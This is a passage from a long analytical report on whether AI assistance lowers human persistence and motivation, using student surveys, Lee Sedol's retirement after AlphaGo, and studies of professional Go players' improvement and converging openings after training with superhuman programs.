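A count of skips cannot separate these explanations, because all of them predict more skipping. Researchers would have to change the experiment:

| Change to the experiment | Result to expect | Explanation it would support |
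|---|---|---|
| Make the assistant take a minute to reply | The AI group skips less | Expecting instant answers |
| Give another group very easy problems first, without AI | They skip as much as the AI group | Contrast with easier work |
| Test persistence on an unrelated kind of puzzle | The difference disappears | Less practice |
| Show people what they can solve alone just before the test | The difference shrinks | Lower confidence |
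| Let people choose when to give up the assistant | The difference shrinks | Annoyance at losing a tool |

A slow assistant would also lead some people to solve more problems themselves, giving them more practice. To avoid this, the researchers could require everyone with AI to copy its answers and vary only the delay. They could also repeat the test a day later, when annoyance should have passed but people who had missed out on practice would still lack it.

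### What students say

Students' accounts suggest further hypotheses. Miranda, Parreño and Rivera (2026), in *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts*, analysed answers from 1,054 students at three universities in the Philippines. Of these, 74 said AI made them feel lazy about schoolwork, 41 said they had lost confidence because they relied on it too much, and 19 said they became impatient with their textbook after using it. One question asked how AI had "negatively affected" students' habits, motivation or focus, so the counts do not measure how common such feelings are.

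Another 59 of these students said they asked AI before they tried to think. If so, the larger effect may be that people no longer start problems themselves. A skip button cannot measure this because it records only when people stop. Researchers could test it by leaving the assistant available and recording how long people work before first consulting it.

In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students described work done with AI as empty. One said that nobody in the group felt they knew more than the AI did, which suggests they did not feel competent. But the project's deadlines also seemed to leave some students with little control over their work. Time pressure could both push students towards AI and make the work less satisfying, in which case taking the AI away would not restore their motivation.

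In interviews for *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), students learning to program who had AI write their code described a more lasting loss of the sense of accomplishment than those who used it only for explanations or finding errors. The way they used AI may have caused this difference, or students who enjoy working things out may choose to use it less.

A survey with more neutral wording gave a very different result. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026) surveyed humanities and social science students, and 65% said AI had increased their motivation to learn, 22% saw almost no change and 13% said their motivation had fallen. These are also self-reports, and students may confuse enjoying their studies more with finding them easier.

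### Studies in which AI raised motivation

Some comparisons between groups also favour AI. In *Effects of Gen-AI integrated science reading activity*, primary school pupils who read about science with AI support became more intrinsically motivated to read than pupils who did a traditional activity. The study attributes this to the AI meeting all three needs in self-determination theory, by offering personal guidance, helping pupils to understand the texts and simulating discussions with peers. The study covered only one year group at one school and did not assign pupils at random. *A Systematic Review of Responses, Attitudes, and Utilization Behaviors on Generative AI* describes another study, in which feedback from a GPT model in a virtual-reality lesson raised motivation more than traditional feedback did.

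These results are compatible with people persisting less once AI help is gone. The pupils had support as part of the activity, while Liu and colleagues measured what people did after losing theirs. A child may read more eagerly with an AI guide but put down a difficult book sooner when she has to read alone. Novelty may also raise motivation for a few lessons and then wear off. A study would have to measure both motivation with the AI and persistence without it to show whether one comes at the expense of the other.

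### Low stakes and short sessions

The Liu experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and participants in the first earned $2.60 however many problems they solved. Someone who skipped the last problems finished sooner for the same money. Both groups were paid this way, so the flat pay does not explain the difference between them, but it made V very small. When V is small, even a slight rise in c can make a person stop. A student whose exam decides her university place, or a doctor with a sick patient, has a much larger V and might not give up any sooner after using AI.

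The effect could also grow with months of daily use or disappear within an hour. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant and say they cannot tell which is more likely. Another randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found no detectable harm from earlier AI use when people answered follow-up questions without it, but those questions also came immediately afterwards and were about the task people had just done.

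Longer studies have mostly measured learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. The working paper estimated that adopting AI raised students' homework scores but lowered their closed-book exam scores. Lower persistence could contribute to that pattern, but so could copying homework, even if students were as willing to work as before.

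*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) follows a drop in the time students spent on mathematics problems after ChatGPT appeared, using eleven quarters of data from a commercial learning platform. This drop is closer to a measure of effort, but a student who pastes in a chatbot's answer also finishes quickly, and she has not given up in the sense that Liu and colleagues measured. The number of problems students abandoned unsolved during supervised work, without access to a chatbot, would be better evidence of whether their persistence had changed.

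## Why Lee Sedol retired

People can also lose motivation without ever having had AI's help. In November 2019 Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had been one of the world's best Go players, retired at 36 and told a news agency that even the best human could no longer be at the top. Writers on AI often treat his retirement as an early sign of what superhuman systems will do to people, although he did not depend on AI when he played.

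### From the match to the farewell games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The board allows about 10^170 positions, far too many for a program to search one by one. According to *From games to biology and beyond*, by Google DeepMind's chief executive (Hassabis, 2026), the company's program AlphaGo first learned plausible moves from human games, then improved by playing against itself.

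Lee turned professional at 12 and won 18 international and 32 domestic titles, CNN reports. He ranked first in the world in the late 2000s. He played five games against AlphaGo in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016 and won only the fourth (*AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*). He had predicted a "landslide" in his own favour. Afterwards he apologised to the South Korean public (*Former Go champion beaten by DeepMind retires after declaring AI invincible*, 2019).

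Lee does not regard the move that turned the fourth game in his favour as his own kind of Go. He said at an anniversary talk that he would never have played it against a person and had only wanted to provoke a bug in AlphaGo (김, 2026, *이세돌 “AI 바둑 실력은 신의 경지…한계에 빠진 인간 이끌어*). He called it the one time he had knowingly gone against his beliefs about the game.

He went on competing for another three years and eight months while the programs improved. In 2017 DeepMind produced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games and beat its predecessor 100 games to nil. In March 2019, after losing a special match to the Chinese player Ke Jie, Lee said the year might be his last as a player. On 19 November he submitted his retirement letter to the Korea Baduk Association, which oversees the country's Go professionals (baduk is the Korean name for Go). His interview with the news agency Yonhap appeared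 the following week, and American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019) lists Vice, the Guardian and Business Insider among the outlets that covered the story.

In December he played three farewell games against HanDol, a South Korean program that had beaten the country's top five players. He took two handicap stones in the first game, which the weaker player places on the board before play begins to even the contest. He told Yonhap that he expected to lose even with the handicap, but he won. He lost the second game, played without a handicap, and the third, in which he took two stones again.

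### Changing explanations

Lee has explained his decision several times, with a different emphasis each time.

| Date | Reason he gave |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | Younger players were getting harder to beat, and he felt exhausted |
| November 2019 | Even the best human would not be at the top, because nobody could beat AI |
| May and June 2020 | AlphaGo had influenced him, and he had begun to doubt the value of Go |
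| July 2024 | He could no longer enjoy playing |
| August 2026 | He had meant to show the way forward in Go, and AI had made that impossible |

In May 2020 a television host asked Lee whether the AlphaGo match had hastened his retirement. Lee replied that he had felt hopeless because AlphaGo wasn't even a person and he could never beat it. DIODEO's *‘라디오스타’ 이세돌vs알파고, 세기의 대결 그날의 생생한 후기 공개* (2020) interpreted this as an admission that the match had some influence on his decision. A month later he said so directly on another programme, as Kim reported in *Lee Sedol*. He said he had learned Go as something academic and artistic, and that the arrival of AI made him question "whether it was really that valuable". He added that he would not turn professional if he could start again.

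In a March 2024 interview with Google Korea, Lee said he had learned Go as an art in which two people, each thinking alone, create a single masterpiece together. He said learning from AI felt like "looking at an answer sheet" (The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*). In July he told the New York Times that losing to AI had meant, in a sense, that his entire world was collapsing. He could no longer enjoy his games, "so I retired" (quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*).

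The fullest explanation is in 연's interview *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력* (2026), for the South Korean newspaper Financial News. Lee had assumed that he would inspire people by advancing the technique of Go or pointing out a broad direction for it. He asked how he could show anyone the way once players had to understand and follow AI. His work as a player had lost its meaning, so he had to find something else to do.

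### Lost rank and lost authorship

Lee described different losses in 2019 and 2026. In 2019 he complained about ranking below a stronger opponent, saying "I'm not at the top even if I become the number one." In 2026 he talked about losing the chance to find new ways of playing that others would learn from.

People can protect their rank by competing only against each other. Sprinters still race although cars are faster, and a Go player can still be the best human. But human-only tournaments don't restore players' authorship of their moves, because players use the programs' ideas against each other. Once professionals learn their openings from AI, someone who spends a month finding a strong new move may only have found what a program would have shown anyone in a minute.

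Losing rank and losing authorship also affect different people. Very few players can lose first place in the world, and a club player who always had thousands of people above her barely notices one more. But she can lose authorship if part of her enjoyment came from working out her own plans and she now looks up the program's choice after every game. Lee's case therefore applies to a small elite if his trouble was mainly losing rank, but it might apply to many people who compose, prove theorems or design things if it was mainly losing authorship.

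Authorship is also closer to intrinsic motivation, because a player who wants to discover something cares about the activity itself, while one who only wants to be first would be just as pleased to win a dull game. Lee's remark that he no longer enjoyed playing fits the loss of authorship better than the loss of first place, although losing can spoil enjoyment too.

In September 2026 Lee said that professionals who had studied AI for years now understood it much better and had started to play a distinctively human Go again (장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*). If he is right, players who kept going may have regained some of the authorship he missed in 2019.

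### How far to trust the later accounts

Lee's 2026 explanation is the most complete, but it may not fully reflect why he retired. He gave it almost seven years after the decision, and after that long, people tend to remember their motives as neater than they were. By then he also knew how much stronger the programs had become.

Some of what he now says about AI cannot have influenced him in 2019. In March 2026 he told an audience at Seoul National University that from about 2020 it had been hard even to hope to beat AI, according to SBS's *'알파고 대국 10년' 이세돌 "AI 바둑 실력, 신의 경지*. He had already retired by 2020. He may also misremember some details. Kim's *Can't stop AI in Go* reports him saying that he had never played AI on even terms after retiring, yet his second game against HanDol had no handicap. The reporter may have shortened what he said.

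The occasion also seems to affect what he stresses. In *8 years later* (Lee, 2024), an essay for Google's blog, he calls himself "quite optimistic" about AI and writes that students can learn far more by studying games that AI has played. He does not mention his retirement. He expressed his regret about the answer sheet in an interview with Google that same month. Financial News interviewed him in 2026 to promote an AI conference where he was to be a main speaker, and its audience would want to hear about AI.

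Still, Lee was already describing Go as scholarship and art in June 2020, seven months after his retirement letter, when he had much less reason to present himself as a guide to the age of AI. He therefore did not invent the loss of authorship as a reason in 2026. Most readers saw only two or three quoted sentences from the 2019 interview, so he may have given this reason then too. Most likely, rank and authorship both troubled him from the start, and he has since learned to explain the second more clearly.

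### Reasons that had little to do with AI

When Lee first spoke of retiring, in March 2019, he was asked why. He pointed to Ke Jie and said that young players like him would be more difficult to beat. He added, "Personally, I also feel exhausted," and did not blame machines. Kazinform's *Go master Lee Se-dol, the only human to beat AI AlphaGo, retires* includes both remarks. They deserve more weight than they usually get because they are the earliest evidence of his motives and the only evidence from before he had decided.

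He had practical reasons too. According to Robitzki's *Human Go Champion Who Lost to AI Says Machines Cannot Be Defeated*, Lee told Yonhap in November that his nationality kept him out of the professional leagues in China and Japan, and he had already left the South Korean one over how it handled money. Robitzki gives no details of the dispute, so we can't tell how much it mattered to him. But with few places left to play, he had less to give up by retiring.

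Lee had also stepped away from the game once before. In June 2009, the Japanese Go association reported that "Yi Se-tol", another spelling of his name, would take a sabbatical from competition (Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2009* (2009)). He was at or near the top of the world rankings, and no program could yet challenge a professional. He later returned, but the break shows at least that he could leave competition for reasons other than AI.

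The AlphaGo match does not seem to have been the hardest contest of his career, either. In 2026 he said that an earlier ten-game match against a human opponent, for the position of world's strongest player, had felt heavier and bigger than AlphaGo (세계일보's *이세돌 “질 자신이 없다”던 말 뒤에 숨겨진 마음… 바둑을 하나의 예술로*). This is a little hard to reconcile with his remark about his world collapsing, but perhaps the implications of the AlphaGo games were harder to bear than the games themselves.

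Competition from human rivals and the rise of AI may not be fully separate explanations for Lee's retirement. Younger players had started to train with strong programs before 2019, which may have made them harder for him to beat. In September 2026 Lee called the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, now widely regarded as the best player, the difference between heaven and earth. He said he would need handicap stones against Shin, and attributed the gap to the enormous progress of AI. But he had been retired for almost seven years by then, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much AI had helped his rivals by 2019.

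### Would he have stayed without AlphaGo?

The reasons Lee gave in 2019 fit the earlier rule that people keep working on a problem when q × V > c. Here q is the chance that another year of hard training takes him back to first place, V is what first place is worth to him, and c is the burden of that year. Ke Jie's generation lowered q, exhaustion raised c, and AlphaGo lowered V.

Reasons like these can be enough together even when none is enough alone. Suppose q starts at 0.4, V at 10 and c at 2. Another year is worth 4 to him, so he plays on. If younger rivals cut q to 0.25, the year is worth 2.5 and he still plays. If AI instead cuts V to 7 while q stays at 0.4, the year is worth 2.8 and he still plays. With both changes it is worth 1.75, which is less than c, so he retires. In that case, he would have stayed if either AlphaGo or Ke Jie's generation had been absent.

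The answer also depends on how likely he was to retire anyway. Suppose a player of his age and record has a 10% chance of retiring in any given year without AI, and AI doubles it to 20%. Over the 3.7 years between the match and the letter, the chance that he retires is 32% without AI (1 − 0.9^3.7) and 56% with it. If AI only ever brings retirement forward, then 24 of every 56 such retirements, or 43%, would not have happened by that date without it. Under these assumptions, he would more likely than not have retired by then without AI. If AI instead raised the yearly chance from 3% to 20%, the share of retirements that would not have happened by then without it would be 81%.

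These percentages are invented, but they show which facts matter. The sabbatical, the exhaustion, the defeat by Ke Jie and the trouble over leagues all suggest that by 2019 Lee was fairly likely to retire even without AI. His own statements suggest that AI added a good deal to that likelihood. Real estimates would require comparing how often former champions in their thirties retired before and after 2016, but there have been few of them. Anything Lee said in 2017 or 2018 about his plans would also help, because it would show whether he was considering retirement before his results gave him another reason.

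The long gap between the match and the letter makes it unlikely that the defeat itself made him retire, but a slower effect is possible. In a lecture in July 2026 he recalled being amazed by AlphaGo Master, a stronger version that appeared in 2017. When AlphaGo Zero followed six months later, he could not even be amazed, because he did not understand what its moves were for (Jo (2026), in *The Match of the Century Against AlphaGo*). A player who lost to a program in 2016 could still hope to catch up, but by the end of 2017 that must have seemed unlikely.

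AlphaGo may also have made retirement easier by making Lee famous outside Go. He has called the match "an incredible stroke of luck that became a turning point in my life" (The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* (2026)), and much of his later work as a speaker and teacher draws on it. If he could already see such opportunities in 2019, AlphaGo gave him a reason to pursue other work, besides making it less worthwhile to stay in Go. This is only a guess, and Lee has not given it as a reason for retiring.

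AI was very probably one reason Lee retired. He said so within days of his retirement letter and has repeated it since. There is much less evidence that he would otherwise have kept playing, and AlphaGo quite possibly brought his retirement forward by only a year or two.

### What others have made of the case

News reports at the time mostly reduced Lee's several reasons for retiring to one. ITPro's *Go champion quits because of "unbeatable" AI* said the technology's invincibility was his primary motive, and CNN wrote of the kind of AI that "pushed him out of competition". Lee does not rank his reasons in the quoted parts of the interview, and Robitzki's summary of it includes two that are not about AI. ITPro also wrongly called him the only human ever to beat an AI Go player. The professional Fan Hui won two time-limited games against AlphaGo during its development.

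The Decoder's 2024 article *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling* states: "Unable to accept defeat, he resigned in 2019". Lee had told the New York Times that the defeat was hard to accept, which is a much weaker statement. He also played professionally for more than three years after the defeat.

Lee has since used stronger language than most of the reporters did. In August 2026 he described himself as the first person to lose his job in the age of AI. 연 notes that he laughed as he said it, and the description is not literally accurate, since nobody dismissed him and the tournaments he left are still running. He lost his reason for doing the job, which is quite different from losing the work itself, as a translator does when clients stop calling.

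Writers on AI have drawn broader lessons from Lee's retirement. *Is AI Making Mastery Obsolete?*, a newsletter article, uses it to ask whether there is any reason to keep playing games that AI has mastered (it also wrongly reports that he lost three of four games, when he lost four of five). One retirement is a poor basis for an answer. Lee became the example because he stopped, and professionals who lost to a program but kept competing made no headlines. The Decoder itself mentions that the chess champions Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, who also have no chance against today's programs, take a calmer view, and Carlsen has called AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, his hero.

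Lee's case is a good example of someone losing motivation when faced with a superior competitor. Nothing in the record suggests that his judgement weakened or that relying on AI made him try less hard. He may well have studied with AI in his last years as a professional, since he speaks of players in general learning from it as if from an answer sheet. But he was already a champion when these programs appeared, and he complained that such study had made Go less worthwhile, without saying that it had made him a worse player.

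More than six years after he retired, Lee said at Seoul National University that it was hard for him even to question a move that AI plays. Deferring to a program so much stronger than any human is probably appropriate, even if the remark sounds like over-reliance when taken alone.

### His life since

Lee has not settled into one new profession. Since retiring he has appeared on television, written books, given lectures, run an academy that teaches Go to children and designed board games. He told 연 that he had not expected to write books or design games when he retired, and that he was still looking for his main occupation. In October 2026 he joined a variety show in which he becomes an ordinary employee. The Korea Daily joked about his employment status in the headline *Lee Sedol — 43-Year-Old 'Unemployed' Go Legend Hands Out Business Cards* (2026).

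Lee made Great Kingdom, one of his board games, because he had concluded that few people would ever take up Go and wanted a game in the same spirit that is easier to start (오마이뉴스's *AI에 이겨본 유일한 사람 이세돌 "인간의 스토리 여전히 중요"* (2026)). Designing games lets him be an author in much the sense that he says he could no longer be as a player.

In February 2025 Lee began a three-year appointment at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology, which lists him as a collaborating professor in mechanical engineering and in its graduate school of AI. The university wants him to help connect AI, Go and its teaching and research.

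A series of public events marked the tenth anniversary of the match in 2026. On 9 March, in the hotel where he had played AlphaGo, Lee asked an AI agent aloud for a Go program and was able to play against one about 20 minutes later. He judged it stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. He said that AI's moves lack the personality and emotion of human ones and that "The human game can continue" (The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it*). A pessimistic speech would have been out of place, because the start-up Enhans organised the event to show the commercial potential of its product, and the sponsors included Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic (The Korea Times' *10 years after AlphaGo, Lee Sedol meets AI again*).

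He was more guarded in April, when he met Hassabis again at a Google event. He said AlphaGo had made him feel that Go players had been "frogs in a well", with a narrow view of a much larger world (The Korea Herald's *Rivals reunite in Seoul a decade after AlphaGo showdown* (2026)). He also warned that people could lose the initiative in thinking to AI, and that this would no longer be collaboration (경향신문's *10년 만에 다시 만난 하사비스-이세돌* (2026)). He was warning about over-reliance, but his warning came from watching how others use AI.

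Lee does not regret the match. Asked in August 2026 whether he would play AlphaGo again if he could return to 2016, he said "of course" and called it a great honour to have been the first to face it. He does regret knowing too little about AI and preparing badly, and he thinks better preparation might have changed a lot. He seems to have more doubts about the profession than about the match. In both 2020 and 2024, he said that in another life he might learn Go without making a career of it.

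Lee advises younger people to build their own knowledge and ability first, because a person needs both to use a tool well. This fits the experiment in which programmers who had an assistant write their code later struggled to find errors in similar code. Lee learned Go long before any program could have given him the answers, so we can't tell from his career whether a child who starts today, with a superhuman program on her phone, would have the patience to follow his advice.

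## How other Go players responded to stronger machines

Lee Sedol retired partly because AI had taken the meaning out of his work, but hundreds of other professionals kept competing. They began to study with superhuman programs, though tournament rules forbid using them during a game. Their tournament games therefore show how well they play unaided, and records of those games date back to long before AlphaGo. If relying on a superhuman system always weakened people's judgement, professionals should have started to play worse.

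### Better moves in the opening

They started to play better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each one, they had KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any human, choose its own best move in the same position. KataGo also estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. The Decision Quality Index of the human move is

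100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move).

If a player would have a 55% chance of winning after KataGo's move and 52% after her own, her move scores 97%. A move that matches KataGo's scores 100%.

Shin and colleagues compared the quality of play across years and months, adjusting for differences between players. Quality changed fairly little between 1950 and 2016. It rose clearly after AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and strong programs became public in 2017.

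They also measured originality by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen in any earlier game in their collection. The Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game that first departs from all earlier ones at move 10 scores 50. The index tends to fall over time because the stock of known sequences keeps growing, but it rose sharply after superhuman AI arrived, which means players were departing from known sequences earlier.

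A regression connected the two measures. These are its estimates of move quality, in percentage points of win rate, compared with an ordinary move before AI:

| Kind of move | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| The first new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| Any other move | 0 | +0.60 |

Before AI, new moves were on average worse than other moves. Afterwards they were nearly as good, having improved by 1.1 percentage points while other moves improved by 0.6. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if gains of 0.6 simply added up, they would be worth 18 percentage points against an opponent who had not improved.

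The claim in the paper's title, that AI helped by increasing novelty, has weaker support. Each game has only one first new move, so the extra improvement in those moves raises the average over 60 moves by less than 0.01 points. Novelty could matter more if an early new move leads to better moves later, but the regression does not test that. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, told Scientific American that the results suggest humans will "massively increase their potential", but a 0.6-point improvement is weak evidence for such a large claim.

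### Did players just memorise the answers?

Players could have learned the program's moves by heart without understanding them. Shin and colleagues ran five tests of this explanation.

Researchers excluded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice and found that the other 60% had improved too, which players could not have achieved by memorising KataGo's best moves. But professionals have trained with several programs, and a move memorised from another program would count as the player's own if it differed from KataGo's choice.

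Next they looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so players could hardly have memorised the best reply to the whole position. The quality of moves 21 to 50 still rose. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because players memorise sequences for a single corner and can use them when the rest of the board is new. One of the games against KataGo in 2026 included such a sequence of more than 50 moves.

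They also examined how players replied when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommendation. These replies had improved too, even though a memorised sequence would have ended at the opponent's move. However, players could have prepared for the most common departures, since the programs show a good reply to any move the user tries.

The last two tests concerned novelty. In the first, new moves still came earlier when Shin and colleagues counted only those that differed from KataGo's choice. In the second, they had a superhuman program play against itself and added the resulting 600,000 moves to the records as if they dated from just before AlphaGo's victory, so that a player who had copied one of these sequences would no longer seem original. The trend hardly changed. But these moves make up only 10,000 games of 60 moves, so many lines that players met in private study may be missing.

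Taken together, the tests make pure memorisation unlikely. Players probably memorised many corner sequences and also became better at judging when to use them.

### How far to trust the measure

Shin and colleagues studied only the first 60 moves of each game because earlier work had found that players learned from AI mainly early in the game. Games between South Korean professionals average 216 moves, so the study leaves out nearly three quarters of a typical game. The results therefore cannot show that professionals improved at the long fights in the middle.

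Using an AI to judge moves creates another problem. KataGo learned from games against itself, so its estimates reflect how a game would go between players like KataGo. Someone who imitates such programs would score well even if her moves gave her no advantage over human opponents. Win rates can't settle this directly, because one player's win is another's loss and the average is always 50%. There is some indirect evidence that the improved moves helped against human opponents. Choi, Kang and colleagues found that younger players, whose moves improved most, won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015 and 2016 and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019.

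Shin and colleagues also had no control group, so something else that changed around 2016 could have contributed, but a coincidence seems unlikely after 66 fairly flat years.

### Seeing how a program weighs its moves

A smaller, earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), did include a comparison group. It analysed 1.3 million moves made by South Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020, and also measured the gap in win probability between the human move and a program's best move.

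The study separated two events. After March 2016, players could study the moves AlphaGo had made, but they could not query the program. In October 2017 an open-source program called Leela Zero was released, followed by tools that let players explore its analysis. For any position, these tools show several promising moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the moves likely to follow. A player can enter a game she has lost, find where her chances fell, and try other moves.

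Some players copied AlphaGo before they had such tools. One move they copied was an invasion at the 3-3 point, which lies three lines in from both edges of a corner. The invasion secures the corner at once, but textbooks had long advised against the standard version in the opening because it gives the opponent too much influence elsewhere, according to DeepMind. AlphaGo left out some of the usual follow-up moves, which gave the opponent less influence. In May 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top player, took a 3-3 point on the seventh move of a game against AlphaGo, and spectators gasped, according to The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017).

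The quality of professional play barely changed between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero. After that, the gap between professionals and the program narrowed markedly in the first 50 moves, but not visibly in moves 51 to 140.

The comparison group consisted of players doing compulsory military service when the programs appeared. They had little time and no powerful computer, and could play in a tournament at most once a month. Their moves did not improve. After October 2017, the gap narrowed by 0.28 percentage points more among players with access than among those in the military. Military service alone probably doesn't explain this, because players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, showed no significant decline.

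Shin and colleagues concluded that people learn more from an AI's "reasoning process" than from its actions. That may be right, but the evidence is not entirely clear. While players could see only AlphaGo's moves, the estimated benefit was 0.08 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 0.18 to a benefit of about 0.34. The effect in that period could therefore have been as large as the later one.

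Besides showing the program's reasoning, the new tools let players analyse as many positions as they liked, including their own mistakes, whereas DeepMind had released a limited number of AlphaGo's games. The tools do not explain in words why a move is good. Players may have learned from prompt feedback on their own decisions rather than from seeing the program's reasoning. They had already chosen a move in a real game before they saw a better one, rather like the Turkish students whose tutor withheld the answer.

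### Which players gained

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) used Leela Zero to evaluate the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. They compared moves before and after February 2017, when an update to an earlier program, Leela, gave the public an AI similar to AlphaGo. Before the update, professionals' moves gave them, on average, a chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best moves would have. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.76 points, or 30%. The number of moves that lowered a player's chance of winning by at least 10 points fell by about a third.

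Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Choi and colleagues did not know how much each person used AI, so they treated youth as a rough sign of heavier use. Since older players used AI too, this comparison probably understates the benefit. Players in China and South Korea also improved more than players in Japan, where AlphaGo had attracted far less interest.

The weakest professionals' moves improved by up to 49.3%, slightly more than the 44.8% for the top tenth. Before AI, a leading player could study with other leading players, while someone ranked 400th mostly could not. Both could now get the same advice from a free superhuman program.

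The benefit was again greatest early in the game. Younger players improved by 0.20 points per move more than older ones over moves 1 to 30, but by only 0.05 more over moves 1 to 180, which implies an advantage of about 0.02 after move 30. A player can prepare openings at home, but in the middle of a game she usually has to think for herself in a position she has never studied. Professionals therefore learned a great deal from AI about openings, but there is much less evidence that it improved their judgement in unfamiliar positions.

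### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won two of three games against KataGo in Seoul. He received a two-stone handicap, and a headline that leaves this out falsely implies that people have caught up with the programs.

In an ordinary game Black moves first, and White receives about 7 extra points as compensation. A point is roughly one intersection of territory. In these games Shin Jin-seo, as Black, started with two stones on the board, and White received only half a point. The Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed in *Go Lives* about the match, put Black's advantage at about 18 points. The Korea Times reported that Shin began the third game with an estimated 99% chance of winning. That estimate assumes play of a quality that humans rarely sustain against KataGo, and many experts had predicted that even one win would be a success.

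He lost the first game, on 17 July. KataGo opened with such an unusual move that he expected it to set traps instead of playing the best moves. Morse recounts that he defended too much, then felt forced to attack and lost the fight he had started.

Shin Jin-seo won the second game by 4.5 points after 290 moves. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, KataGo began a long, intricate corner sequence in which one wrong move can badly damage a position. Shin played more than 50 moves of it without an error. By then a quarter of the board was settled, which left KataGo less room to complicate the game and catch up. According to Morse, Shin had memorised the answers from KataGo's own analysis.

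Shin Jin-seo needed judgement as well as memory to win the game. He had planned to avoid fighting, but in the middle of the game he saw a chance to split a large group of white stones. He checked that he had enough time left, attacked with move 102 and won the fight. He had no program to consult, so he had to decide for himself whether the risk was worth taking.

In the third game he concentrated on securing territory and won by 11.5 points after 221 moves. If he started about 18.5 points ahead, KataGo gained 14 points on him in the second game and only 7 in the third. Those 7 points are close to White's usual compensation for moving second, which would suggest he could have held his own in an even game. Morse points this out but does not believe it, because he thinks the organisers had turned down features that make KataGo more aggressive in handicap games. They may let it calculate during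 its opponent's turns next time.

Shin Jin-seo was also cautious, saying he could not claim with confidence that he would beat KataGo consistently with two stones. Three games are too few to tell. According to Morse, another program, FineArt, wins about 90% of casual two-stone games against professionals. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three only 3% of the time, so Shin Jin-seo's chances under the match conditions were probably better than 10% per game. But a player with a one-in-three chance in each game would win the series 26% of the time, despite losing most games in the long run.

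Park Jung-sang, a professional player and commentator, credited Shin Jin-seo's result to a decade of training with AI. Without it, he said, "even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult". This is an informed opinion, but nobody can check it, because we can't know how Shin would have played if he had grown up without AI, and no top player of 2016 faced today's KataGo with two stones. Shin also spent months studying KataGo, which may have helped as much as his years of general training. Lee won one of his two handicap games against HanDol in 2019, but the results are not comparable because HanDol is a different program.

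### More uniform openings

The programs that improved professional openings also made them more alike. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and recorded the standard patterns, meaning the first eight alternating moves in a corner. For 15 years, the four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of all patterns played. After strong programs became public, the top four made up as much as 37%. A pattern that had almost never appeared before became the most popular and soon accounted for 18.7%.

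A second measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squared shares of all the patterns, which equals the chance that two randomly chosen corners contain the same pattern. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, or from about one in 200 to one in 20.

Openings became more novel by one measure and more uniform by another. The Novelty Index is based on the order of moves over the whole board, while Choi and colleagues looked at one corner at a time. Players can combine a few popular corner patterns in many ways, so a game can be new as a whole even though each corner looks familiar.

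The best players converged most on the same patterns. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those begun by players in the top tenth and 52.6% of those begun by players in the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that the top players understood better how to continue after an unfamiliar AI pattern. This fits the finding that weaker players improved their moves slightly more, because they had more mistakes to correct.

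Some of the loss of variety may have other causes. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in opening moves. A recent decline in diversity also coincided with a change in who played whom, from many small groups of players to a few large ones. Beheim's measures include the first two moves, which offer few sensible choices, so they may miss much of the change that Choi and colleagues found in eight-move patterns.

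Go players also conformed before AI. Beheim describes an eighth move that had become popular in the late 1980s and won a respectable share of games. In 1996 the celebrated player Go Seigen called it poor, and professionals soon stopped playing it. A program that evaluates every move for every player can have the same effect on a much larger scale.

Uniform openings can still lead to complex games. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled areas of a board depend on one another. When this "tension" is high, one move can affect several fights at once. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension was higher after AlphaGo than before, which suggests players became more willing to leave several areas unresolved.

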